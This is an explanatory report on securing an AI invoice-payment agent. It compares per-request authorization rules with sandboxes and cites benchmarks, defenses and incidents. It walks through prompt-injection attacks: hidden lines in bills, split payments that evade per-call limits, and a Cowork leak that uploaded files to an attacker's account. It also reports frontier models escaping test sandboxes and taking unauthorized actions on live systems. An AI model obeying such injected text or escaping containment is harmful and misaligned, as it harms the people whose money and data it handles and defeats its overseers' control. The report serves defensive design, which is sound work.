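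*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment rules in a simulated bank, attributes its zero result to a correctly configured policy and limits the claim to payments. No test of the enforcement software would catch a typing error that raised the payment limit to $500,000.

Most companies already have payment rules in a handbook, and several systems translate such documents into code. *NOMOS* (2026) checks requests with a gate that relies only on facts from real tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't get a payment through just by claiming that someone approved it. The gate decides in microseconds without consulting a model.

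Enforcing a written policy can help an agent finish its work. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translated an airline's and a retailer's customer-service policies into Datalog, a language for logical rules. Their system, FORGE, checked three models' tool calls on 164 tasks from another public benchmark, with four attempts at each task. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, though one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks. FORGE returns a reason with each refusal, so the agent can correct its mistake and try again.

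### Rules written for one task

A standing rule has to allow everything the agent might need to do on any day. If Ana asks only for a summary of unpaid bills, the agent has no reason to pay anyone, but the standing rule would still let it.

Writing a new policy by hand for each request would take too long, so in *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model do it. The model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads any outside text. In one example, the request is "Pay my Acme invoice", and the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before paying. The payee must be Acme, and the amount must match what the agent read.

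In their security test, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, then looked for any series of calls the policy would permit that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a simple list of allowed tools for each task.

| Test | Attacks blocked by a tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
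| Toolathlon: 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The Toolathlon benchmark has longer tasks in realistic software. It doesn't include attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote their own and aimed them at tools that each task needed. A list of allowed tools does little to stop these attacks, because it has to include the tools they target. The manufacturer has the same problem, because an agent that pays bills must have the payment tool.

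Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no policy. Some tasks failed because the policy writer guessed about unseen data. For example, one rule required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Checking a call against the fixed rules took less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took an average of 43 to 100 seconds on AgentDojo, depending on the model, and 148 seconds on Toolathlon. That delay is tolerable if Ana hands over one batch of bills each morning, but not if she wants a quick answer about a single bill.

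The main weakness is vague requests. A request such as "Handle the day's bills" doesn't give the details, so they have to come from the bills. Sapien can leave a gap in the policy and fill it after the agent has read a document that the user told it to follow. This works well when the document is Ana's own to-do list, but a hidden line in a supplier's bill could become part of the rule meant to guard against it.

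### Rules on where the data came from

For a bank account, the manufacturer can simply compare the number in the request with the one on file. Tracking the origin of data is more useful when there is no list of acceptable values, as with the text of an email. FORGE does it by recording every message, tool call and result, and which of them may have influenced which. Suppose a bill contains a hidden instruction to send out other suppliers' bank details:

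1. The agent reads the bill, and FORGE marks the text as untrusted.
2. The agent opens the file of bank details, and FORGE marks the contents as sensitive.
3. The agent tries to email an outside address. The email may depend on both texts, so FORGE blocks it.

A language model can mix together everything it has read, so a cautious system treats every later call as influenced by all the earlier text. This problem is called label creep. Once the invoice agent has opened its first bill, such a system would treat every payment the agent requests as untrusted.

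Palumbo and colleagues measured the downside of that caution on AgentDojo. All three setups below include the benchmark's own defense, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Setup | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| With strict tracking of everything the agent has read | 33.2% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
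| With rules on the origin of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

The argument rules let the agent act after it has read untrusted text, as long as the user asked for that kind of action and the target comes from a source the rules allow. They stop nearly as many attacks as strict tracking and recover more than half of the tasks that strict tracking loses. The remaining loss of 21 percentage points is still large.

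*Trident* (2026) redesigns the agent around the same idea. In its main example, which is close to the manufacturer's, an employee asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email that contains an invoice and a planted line saying that the bank details have changed. Trident divides the job among three language models and uses ordinary code to check everything they produce. One model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, one reads that text but can't call tools, and one writes the task's rules before the email is opened.

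The planner learns about the email through closed questions. "Does it contain an invoice?" has two possible answers, or one bit of information. "Which of our three vendors sent it?" has three, or about 1.58 bits. The two answers have six possible combinations, so they let the email steer the planner in at most six ways. The planner can pass the sealed amount to the payment tool without seeing it, and an administrator's rule caps the amount at $5,000. The account must come from the vendor's record, so the payment can't go to the bank account planted in the email.

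A total budget of *b* bits limits an attacker to choosing among at most 2^*b* courses of action. The researchers have a computer-checked proof of this, but the limit is loose in practice. The median run on their own benchmark used at least 19 bits on answers alone, which allows more than 500,000 courses of action. No run reached its budget, so they credit their results to the sealed data, the rules and user approval.

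The benchmark has 45 tasks, and in most of them what the agent should do depends partly on untrusted text. These results are for GPT-4.1. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) presents two earlier systems, CaMeL and FIDES, as leading examples of controlling how data flows through an agent.

| Defense | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded if the user approved everything |
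|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with user approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL does badly because it fixes its plan before it reads any data. On AgentDojo, where the data seldom changes the plan, it completed 46.4% of attacked runs with the same model. Trident's researchers wrote the test that favors it, but FIDES with approvals still beat Trident there by 75.2% to 64.4% when both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers deliberately chose older models because the newest ones resist this kind of attack. A Trident run cost $0.10 to $0.24 and took 34 seconds on average with GPT-4.1.

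The source of the rules also matters. Progent, another system in the comparison, lets a model update the policy as tool results arrive, and those results can contain injected instructions to widen permissions. When the user approved every update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

All of these rules depend on an accurate record of where data came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds instructions that make the agent name the source of each argument, but a hijacked agent might name a false source. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead searches the text the agent sends for fragments of registered documents. The researchers found that rewriting a parameter could get past this check. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, the check also blocked at least one action.

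### Permitted calls that combine into harm

Zhang and colleagues describe a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a domain name record. The value is the server's secret key, so copying it lets whoever controls the domain read the key, even though reading a file and updating a record are both routine actions.

The invoice agent could do something similar with money. Ana's limit is $5,000, so a hidden line asking for $9,400 fails, but two lines asking for $4,700 each succeed if the rule checks one payment at a time. Kodathala acknowledges that aiAuthZ has this weakness, as does any gateway that approves calls one by one. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tests for it directly, with scenarios that include seven workflows in which each step is plausible but the combination may not be, such as opening sensitive data and then contacting an outside address.

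A stateful rule takes earlier calls into account, as do the contextual algorithms in NIST's guide. In AGATE, a grant can limit the size of each payment, the total, the number of uses and the time. Suppose Ana's grant for supplier 118 allows two payments totaling up to $5,000 until 17:00. The agent pays a bill for $4,200, which leaves $800. A second request, for $4,700, fails even though the supplier is on file and the amount is within Ana's limit. AGATE counts a payment against the grant just before the tool runs, so the $4,200 would still be used up if the bank later rejected the payment.

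Rules can also require steps to happen in a certain order. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that look up drug side effects. The agents must get approval in each session before they query the government's drug-label database. Without enforcement, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With enforcement, they got no data until they had approval, and all 15 answers were still correct. The mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mostly because agents tried to query the database before asking for approval.

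All enforcement points have to share one running total of the agent's spending, because two with separate totals would each let the agent spend $5,000. Sharing the total requires a network trip for a check that could otherwise stay local. Somebody also has to decide how long the system keeps the total. If the total is tied to a grant that covers one task, it will be gone by the next morning.

Harm can also be spread over several agents. AEGIS, a system by Li and colleagues that monitors agents on shared scientific computers, raises an alert when one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards. Agents that work together do this routinely, so each agent's profile has to state whether it may exchange data with others. The rules on permitted behavior detected 75% of the researchers' own attacks, and AEGIS needed patterns of known injections to catch the rest.

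### Sending the unclear cases to a person

A bill might be $60 higher than the order because of a delivery charge. There may be no rule for that, so the manufacturer could ask Ana.

The best evidence on how well people answer such questions comes from Claude Code, which used to ask for permission before most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

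Anthropic therefore ran a test through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ana would. But that was true throughout a session, so it can't easily explain the decline.

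People pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger. Even so, Ana would probably do better if she got one list of proposed payments each morning, with the matching orders beside them, instead of 40 separate pop-ups.

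Trident limits how much damage a tired reviewer can do. An approval covers one exact call, which must still pass the administrator's rules, so Ana could not approve a payment to an account that isn't on file. Trident requested approval about once per attacked run. No attack succeeded on the paper's own benchmark, but the test assumed a user who rejects every request that shows the attacker's action. If the user caught only 13.6% of those requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 3.5% of attacks would succeed with GPT-4.1.

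### Letting a model decide

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks commands. Harmless actions such as reading files skip the check. The rest go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

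The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and removes the tool results because any injected text would be there.

Anthropic first tested auto mode on three sets of commands:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands from its employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
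| 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% figure represents about nine cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

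Later results are better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with artificial cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models with no safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

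Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users normally choose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in their work. All these figures come from Anthropic or companies working with it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

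The evidence favors the model over a person who answers dozens of prompts about code, but it doesn't settle who should approve payments. A judge that worked like auto mode would receive Ana's request to handle the day's bills and the agent's request to pay $4,700 to a supplier on file. It would have no basis for blocking the payment, because the only evidence of fraud is in the bill, which Anthropic's design withholds from the judge. If the judge read the bill, the hidden line could mislead it too. Anthropic found a similar gap in its February exercise, where the harmful instruction came from the user.

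Sapien uses a model more safely. After a call passes the fixed rules, the policy can use a model to answer one narrow question, such as whether an email accurately summarizes a particular document. The answer can block the call but can't permit anything the rules forbid. Tiffany and colleagues found that these questions added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per task on AgentDojo. The manufacturer could use one to check whether the goods on a bill match those on the purchase order. A criminal who fooled the model could still cause a payment of no more than $5,000, and only to a supplier the company already knows.

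## Does a sandbox contain an agent better than per-request checks?

A per-request check applies only when the agent sends a request to a resource. If the manufacturer's agent deletes a folder of bills on its own machine, the payments service never receives a request, so its rules can't prevent the deletion. A sandbox restricts the agent's files and connections whatever the agent is trying to do. But once the agent can reach the payments service, the sandbox can't check whether the company owes a payment.

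*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also points out that an agent in a secure container can still get out through a proxy it is authorized to use. A written instruction such as "Pay only Acme" restricts nothing until engineers turn it into identities, network routes, permissions and rules that software enforces.

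### Anthropic's three sandboxes

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains its Claude models in three products. The third uses a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

| Design | What the agent's code can reach | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Container on Anthropic's servers (claude.ai) | Temporary files that last one session | A start-up delay, and no access to the user's own files |
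| Operating-system sandbox on a developer's machine (Claude Code) | Can read files but change them only in the project folder; no network by default | Little delay, but the user has to understand commands to approve exceptions |
| Virtual machine on a desktop (Claude Cowork) | A folder the user chooses, plus a settings folder | A full virtual machine has to start, and security tools can't see inside it |

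Anthropic chose each design to suit its users. Developers can usually judge whether a command is dangerous, but Cowork is for office workers, who mostly can't, so its boundary doesn't depend on their approval.

Adding the sandbox to Claude Code cut its permission prompts by 84%. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but fewer prompts should help users pay attention to each one.

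However, a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox's restrictions. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command without them. The first version of Cowork avoided this by putting the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where nothing had the authority to grant exceptions. But Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside it and left only code execution inside.

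It also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with databases on the user's computer. The virtual machine no longer restricts those tools, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

The sandbox also has to be in place before the agent's software reads anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code from a project folder run before the developer agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now loads a project's settings only after the developer agrees.

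Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account because most sandbox products lack thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. A company buying a sandbox product should ask which parts of the agent run outside the sandbox.

### The leak through an approved destination

An egress control is a rule on where a program may send data. Cowork had one, and an attacker could still get files out:

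1. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to Anthropic's file service, using the attacker's key.
3. The egress proxy checked the destination. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic, so the address was on the approved list and the proxy let the upload through.
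4. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

The security firm PromptArmor reported the Cowork vulnerability in January 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). Researchers had first detected it in Claude Code the previous October, and PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged it there but not fixed it.

The proxy correctly enforced its rule, but the rule covered only where data was going, and the same address served Anthropic's other customers, including the attacker. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination amounts to a "capability grant", because the agent can then use every function available there. Anthropic had approved the address so that Cowork could call its model, but this also let Cowork upload files to anyone's account.

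To fix this, Anthropic added a per-request check on outgoing traffic. A proxy inside the virtual machine examines requests to Anthropic's own services and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key.

An ordinary check at the destination would not have helped, because Anthropic's file service received a valid key and a request to store files in that key's account, which it should allow. Only the virtual machine had the information that the key came from somewhere else. Per-request authorization normally protects the owner of the resource, but the victim here was the owner of the data.

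In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, calls a list of approved destinations the strongest control against prompt injection because it leaves an attacker nowhere to send the data. Anthropic's own incident shows that this is true only if the attacker can't have an account at any approved destination.

The manufacturer could easily make the same mistake. If its agent stores bills with a cloud provider that uses one address for all its customers, approving that address also lets the agent send data to a criminal's account. The manufacturer should restrict the agent to the manufacturer's own account. A proxy can enforce that, but it has to decrypt the traffic to read the credential, so an intruder who took over the proxy could read everything the agent sends.

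Some outgoing data remains hard to restrict. If the manufacturer uses a model hosted by the model's developer, the agent has to send that developer the text of each bill. Podala Narasimha therefore counts the model's address as a remaining route for data to leave, one that contracts and rules on where data may be stored have to cover.

### Damage that stays inside the sandbox

The opposite problem arises when the agent never contacts another service. Suppose a bill contains a hidden instruction to delete every file in the invoice folder. No policy enforcement point checks the agent's access to its own files, and a basic sandbox allows the deletion because the agent needs write access to that folder to do its job.

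Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage anything in Cowork's shared folder. To limit this, users can choose whether to share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The last option would prevent deletion, but an agent that can change a file could presumably still replace its contents with nonsense.

Backups help with both sandboxes and per-request checks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files. If someone notices that a task has gone wrong, the company can go back to the earlier version.

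A small change may go unnoticed for longer. If the agent changes the amount on a stored bill from $4,200 to $4,900 and then requests $4,900, a check that compares the request with the altered bill would approve the payment. Restoring the file would not recover the money. The manufacturer should keep the original bills in a read-only folder and have the payments service check each request against them.

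The operating system can also enforce per-request checks inside the sandbox. In Podala Narasimha's example, monitoring software kills any sandboxed program that tries to open a folder where login tokens are normally stored. This works for files the agent should never open, but it is much less useful for files the agent has to edit, because the operating system can't check whether the new text is correct.

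### Four actions compared

The table compares per-request checks at the services and tools the agent calls with a sandbox that contains the invoice folder and a short list of approved destinations.

| Action | Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete local files | Sandbox | Deletion outside the invoice folder | Damage inside the folder | The agent can't work with files elsewhere |
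| | Per-request check | Deletion through a tool that checks requests | Deletion by code the agent runs itself | Every file operation has to go through a checked tool |
| Pay a supplier | Sandbox | Payment through a service that isn't approved | Any wrong payment through the approved service | None beyond setup, but blocking the payments service would end the agent's job |
| | Per-request check | Wrong supplier, account or amount | An invented bill within the limits | Somebody has to maintain the rules and handle wrong refusals |
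| Upload a document | Sandbox | Upload to an unapproved address | Upload to another customer's account at an approved address | Legitimate new sites fail until someone approves them |
| | Per-request check | Upload with the wrong credential or to the wrong account | The wrong document sent to the right account | A proxy has to decrypt and read the traffic |
| Chain permitted calls | Sandbox | A chain that needs an unapproved destination | A chain that uses only approved ones | The company may have to split the job between two agents |
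| | Per-request check | A chain that breaks a rule about earlier calls | Any chain, if the system judges each call alone | Enforcement points have to share a record of earlier calls |

Per-request checks have the clearest advantage for payments, because good and bad payments go to the same service. Even then, the check may need information about where the recipient's details came from, as in FORGE and Trident. *AGENTCAP* (2026) combines this kind of rule with a short-lived signed permit for each approved call. The permit is tied to the action, resource, session and stated purpose, and it limits how many times the agent can use it.

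Permitted calls can combine in a way that nobody planned. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to outages. It could read logs, post in Slack and draft a report. In November 2025, the company upgraded the agent's model from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any engineer arrived. It then used Slack to request a fix from a second agent, which could write code.

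Both agents stayed within their permissions, but the first could now, in effect, propose code changes. This did no harm because an engineer had to review the fix before it went live. Anthropic welcomed the behavior and now uses it regularly. The manufacturer should still set an agent's limits according to everything it can reach, including other agents, since a better model may use access that the old one ignored.

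### Credentials outside the sandbox

A sandbox is much safer if it contains no passwords or tokens worth stealing. In the cloud version of Anthropic's Cowork, the agent sends requests without the user's real credential. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential and forwards each request to the service, so even an agent under an attacker's full control can't copy the credential. The desktop version keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for one session. An administrator can cancel that token without locking out the user.

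Having a proxy add credentials to an agent's requests would have left the coding agent in Anthropic's February exercise with no cloud credentials to send out. It does less to protect payments. If a proxy adds Ana's payment token to every request, a hijacked agent can't steal the token but can still spend money with it, so the proxy or the payments service has to check what each request would do.

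### Designs that use both

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each conversation with an agent its own isolated instance. The agent runs in one container and its tool servers run in others, with separate files and processes. The platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually a tool server's and never the agent's. A flaw in a PDF-reading tool would therefore not expose the key for a payments tool.

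Each agent also receives its own certificate when it starts and can connect only to services that a policy permits. By default, the platform stops the agent and deletes its network identity after five idle minutes. It keeps the agent's files for the next session, so a malicious note saved in them would still be there.

Benkovich and Valkov argue that even a compromised model on Agyn can't leak credentials or reach unauthorized services. They support this by describing the platform's design and comparing its features with those of four other platforms, but they don't report any test attacks on it. The network policies control which services an agent can reach, so the manufacturer would still need its own rules on suppliers and amounts. Agyn does not yet enforce hard spending limits.

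Podala Narasimha's October 2026 framework for Kubernetes puts more weight on the content of each request. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. Applied to the manufacturer, the design would work like this:

1. The agent's container can reach only a gateway, the model and the system that looks up network addresses. It has no direct route to the payments service.
2. Any code the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox, normally with no outside network access and no credentials.
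3. The gateway checks the agent's identity, Ana's permissions, and the tool and values in each request.
4. A tool server behind the gateway holds the payment credential and passes on approved requests.
5. The payments service applies its own rules, in case someone has misconfigured the gateway or found a way around it.

For a large payment, the gateway could also hold the request until Ana approves it. As in Trident, her approval would cover only that exact request and would expire.

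The sandbox makes the gateway's checks hard to avoid, and the gateway decides which payments may leave the sandbox. This design also makes the agent easier to stop. If every route to other systems goes through a check, the security team can cut the agent off from those systems by revoking its identity and gateway sessions, even if its program keeps running.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks stopped or time added, and the assessment of which layers cover which threats is the author's own. The amount of work depends on the cloud provider. In late 2026, Google's Kubernetes service had a managed sandbox for agents and Microsoft's could isolate programs in small virtual machines, but Amazon's had no managed equivalent. Amazon's standard network rules also couldn't filter traffic by domain name. A manufacturer using Amazon would have to install and maintain both the sandbox and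 the domain filter itself.

### What monitoring tools can't see

Isolation can also hide the agent from the company's security team. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. On a computer running Cowork, this software detects a virtual machine but can't inspect the programs inside it. Anthropic offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, and acknowledged that these were not the same as live monitoring.

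By July, according to Clinton, administrators could have Cowork stream a record of each tool call, including the values in the call, the result and the user's identity, to their own monitoring system. Cowork's activity was still missing from Anthropic's formal audit logs. The stream also includes the text of users' prompts by default, so a company that turns it on may collect more about its employees than it intended.

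Per-request checks produce better records than a sandbox of what the agent asks other services to do, because each decision can be logged, but they don't record what happens to local files. Neither the sandbox's logs nor the per-request logs necessarily reveal an attack, because a misled agent's calls can look normal, so the manufacturer would need to keep both the bill that the agent read and a record of the payment that followed.

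### Containing the strongest models

AI companies also use sandboxes to test unreleased models, often with some safeguards turned off to measure what a model can do. Several of those sandboxes failed in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's models got out of test environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the models got out through an internal service they were allowed to use for installing software. As in the Cowork leak, an approved destination allowed more than its owner had intended. OpenAI now aims to design its networks so that breaking into one supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet.

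Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organizations. They used a connection that a configuration error had left open, rather than breaking out of the sandbox. The models had been told there was no connection. The earliest incident was in April, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner noticed until July. The rate was only about one run in 23,500, but that is little reassurance when the boundary was missing. The manufacturer can guard against this error by regularly trying to reach a forbidden address from inside its sandbox.

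Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a third case, a UK AI Security Institute test in which researchers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions on live systems. The institute said that the model hadn't escaped its sandbox and found no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A sandbox that permits general internet access can't separate acceptable uses of that access from unacceptable ones.

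ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and added a system that detects and blocks escape attempts. OpenAI also strengthened its defenses, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the company paused training again in September after its agents escaped a second time.

In May, Anthropic reported that the established isolation software in its products had held, but its own custom proxy had failed. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had its strongest models attack its new offline environments. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. These tests suggest that companies can't count on established isolation software to hold against stronger models.

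Reports on how common such behavior is need careful reading. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior. The cases include failed attempts and deliberate stress tests, and most are not known to have caused harm. Mills also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but the tasks in those tests were impossible to solve without escaping.

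In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited sources who said that recent advances had made the strongest internal models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

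The invoice agent would face much easier conditions, because it would use a released model with its safeguards on and nobody would ask it to hack anything. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The incidents don't suggest that per-request checks are safer than sandboxes, because the models also got past access controls at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

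### Which control should come first?

Anthropic recommends building containment first and then working on the model's behavior. A boundary still works when nobody recognizes the attack, as in the February exercise. It also covers actions that nobody thought to write a rule for. And the company doesn't have to redesign it for each new model, although a much stronger model may require a stronger boundary.

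In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue for authorization because an agent's permissions should depend on its current task, whereas a sandbox's limits usually last for a whole session. Their system INTENTCAP, like Sapien, has a language model write the permissions for each task and fixed code enforce them. It also takes the workflow's instructions and the agent's environment into account. It blocked the violations they tested without refusing harmless actions.

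Authorization at the resource also covers callers outside the sandbox. A thief with a stolen token, or a colleague's agent running on an unprotected laptop, would face the same payment rule.

Which to start with depends on where the worst loss could happen. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may be able to read the whole disk and run any command, so containment should come first. The invoice agent can do the most damage by paying suppliers, which it does through a service the manufacturer controls, so the payment rules on that service should come first. Even if the sandbox failed, those rules would let a hijacked agent acting for Ana pay only suppliers on file, up to her limit. If the rules failed, the agent could send any amount to anyone from inside a working sandbox, because the sandbox has to let it reach the payments service.
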